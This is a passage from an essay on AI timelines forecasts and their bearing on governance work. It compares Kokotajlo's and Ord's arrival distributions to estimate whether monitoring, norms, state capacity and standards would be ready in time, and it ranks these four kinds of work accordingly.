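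He used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much influence. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose some of its expected value and still be the better choice.

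The 80% is somewhat generous, because a book that comes out a week before transformative AI is counted as being just as useful as one that comes out ten years before. Ord also mentions that work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. That favours quick projects even for someone who expects AI to arrive late.

### Forecasts since Ord's essay

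Two weeks after Ord published, the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that its members' median dates for AI that matches top experts had moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

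| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three work together and use the same model, yet their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

In November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their views had changed a lot since August, when even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now believed it was. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

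In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks they changed their minds too fast. He largely accepts that AI research is accelerating. But METR studied only AI research, and an AI that excels at it might still lack the data to master other work. An AI system can run thousands of programming experiments overnight, whereas a trial of a new drug takes years. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that there are many sceptics.

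*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, which gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. But individual forecasts are unstable. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, records that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and then moved earlier again. A standards committee that followed his forecasts would have changed its plans twice before finishing a standard. This is a practical reason to use Ord's broad distribution, even for people who trust Kokotajlo most.

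The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, transformative AI will arrive later than forecast, and there will be more time for tasks that take longer.

### Will the work be ready in time?

If *F*(*t*) is the probability that AI has arrived by date *t*, then a task that ends at *t* has this chance of finishing first:

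chance of finishing in time = 1 − *F*(*t*)

A two-year task that starts in January 2027 ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, puts 27% on arrival by the end of 2028, so the task has a 73% chance of finishing in time. A four-year task with the same start date ends in January 2031 and has about a 50% chance, because his median is 2030.

Ord's own median arrival date is 2038, but working out the chances for each task also requires his estimates for earlier dates: a 10% chance of arrival within three years of March 2026 and about 20% within five. Those periods end within about two months of when the two tasks would finish, so the two-year task has about a 90% chance of finishing before arrival and the four-year task about 80%.

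| Task starting in January 2027 | Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 73% | about 90% |
| Four years | about 50% | about 80% |

A task that does start in January 2027 has slightly better chances, because the earliest possible arrival dates will have passed. Kokotajlo put roughly 10% on arrival by early 2027. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, dividing his remaining probabilities by 0.9 raises 73% to 81% and 50% to about 56%. Both rise in the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

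Under Kokotajlo's distribution, the four-year task is the better choice if its result would be at least about 1.5 times (73/50) as valuable as that of the two-year task. Under Ord's, it needs to be only about 1.1 times (90/80) as valuable. When people disagree about a goal's value, their estimates often differ by much more than that, and sometimes they disagree about whether it has any value. With either distribution, working out which tasks help is therefore more important than refining the forecast.

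Under the November forecast, by contrast, AI has a 35–65% chance of matching top experts before 2028, so even a one-year task has only a 35–65% chance of finishing before that happens, and a four-year task has a lower chance. Someone who believes this forecast has a strong reason to choose quick tasks.

### Ranking the four kinds of work

To rank monitoring, norms, state capacity and standards, a planner needs a lead time for each. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are due to have outside auditors by the end of December, so six months seems enough to establish a simple norm. Reasonable guesses are also six months to add a new measurement to an existing monitoring programme, and two years to hire a government team and give it legal powers. Europe's first harmonised AI standard took 41 months, or four years rounded up. The six-month chances below come from interpolating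 between Ord's dates, and the rankings also reflect how useful each result would be.

| Kind of work | Lead time | Ready in time, Kokotajlo | Ready in time, Ord | Rank, Kokotajlo | Rank, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 months | 87% | 95% | 1 | 2 |
| Norms | 6 months | 87% | 95% | 2 | 4 |
| State capacity | 2 years | 73% | 90% | 3 | 1 |
| Standards | 4 years | 50% | 80% | 4 | 3 |

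Under Kokotajlo's distribution, monitoring comes first because it is quick and because companies and officials need the results before they can act. Norms come next because, although they are fragile, they may not have to last long, and today's leading companies will probably still be leading. Building state capacity is slower, but a new team's first few members can be useful long before the team is complete. A formal standard has only an even chance of being ready in time.

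State capacity moves to first place under Ord's distribution, because a government that learns to test AI in 2029 may have nine years or more to use the skill and train other people. Monitoring is still valuable, and a long record is better than a short one. Norms drop to last because a promise by six companies in 2026 may mean little in 2038, when some of them may no longer exist, unless legislators have made it binding. Standards rank higher because they will probably be ready and committees can revise them.

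Monitoring ranks above norms and standards under both distributions, and state capacity ranks above standards. Whether monitoring or state capacity comes first depends on the arrival date, but a government can partly avoid the choice by hiring people to test models, which improves both. This also suits Dafoe's approach, because these people will be useful whichever plan is needed.

The low rank for standards applies to the full European procedure. The EU's code of practice took about 11 months, so a similar document would have almost as good a chance of being ready in time as a new norm. The ranking is also about where society should put additional effort, not what each person should do. An engineer with twenty years on standards committees would probably achieve more by writing a standard than by retraining as a model tester.

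Someone who accepts the November forecast might put a coordinated pause ahead of all four. Monitoring would still come early, because each company would want evidence that the others had stopped. A lasting pause would also make the slow work more likely to finish in time. A standard that takes four years would probably come too late for AI that arrives in 2027, but it would be ready with nine years to spare if governments managed to delay superintelligence to 2040.
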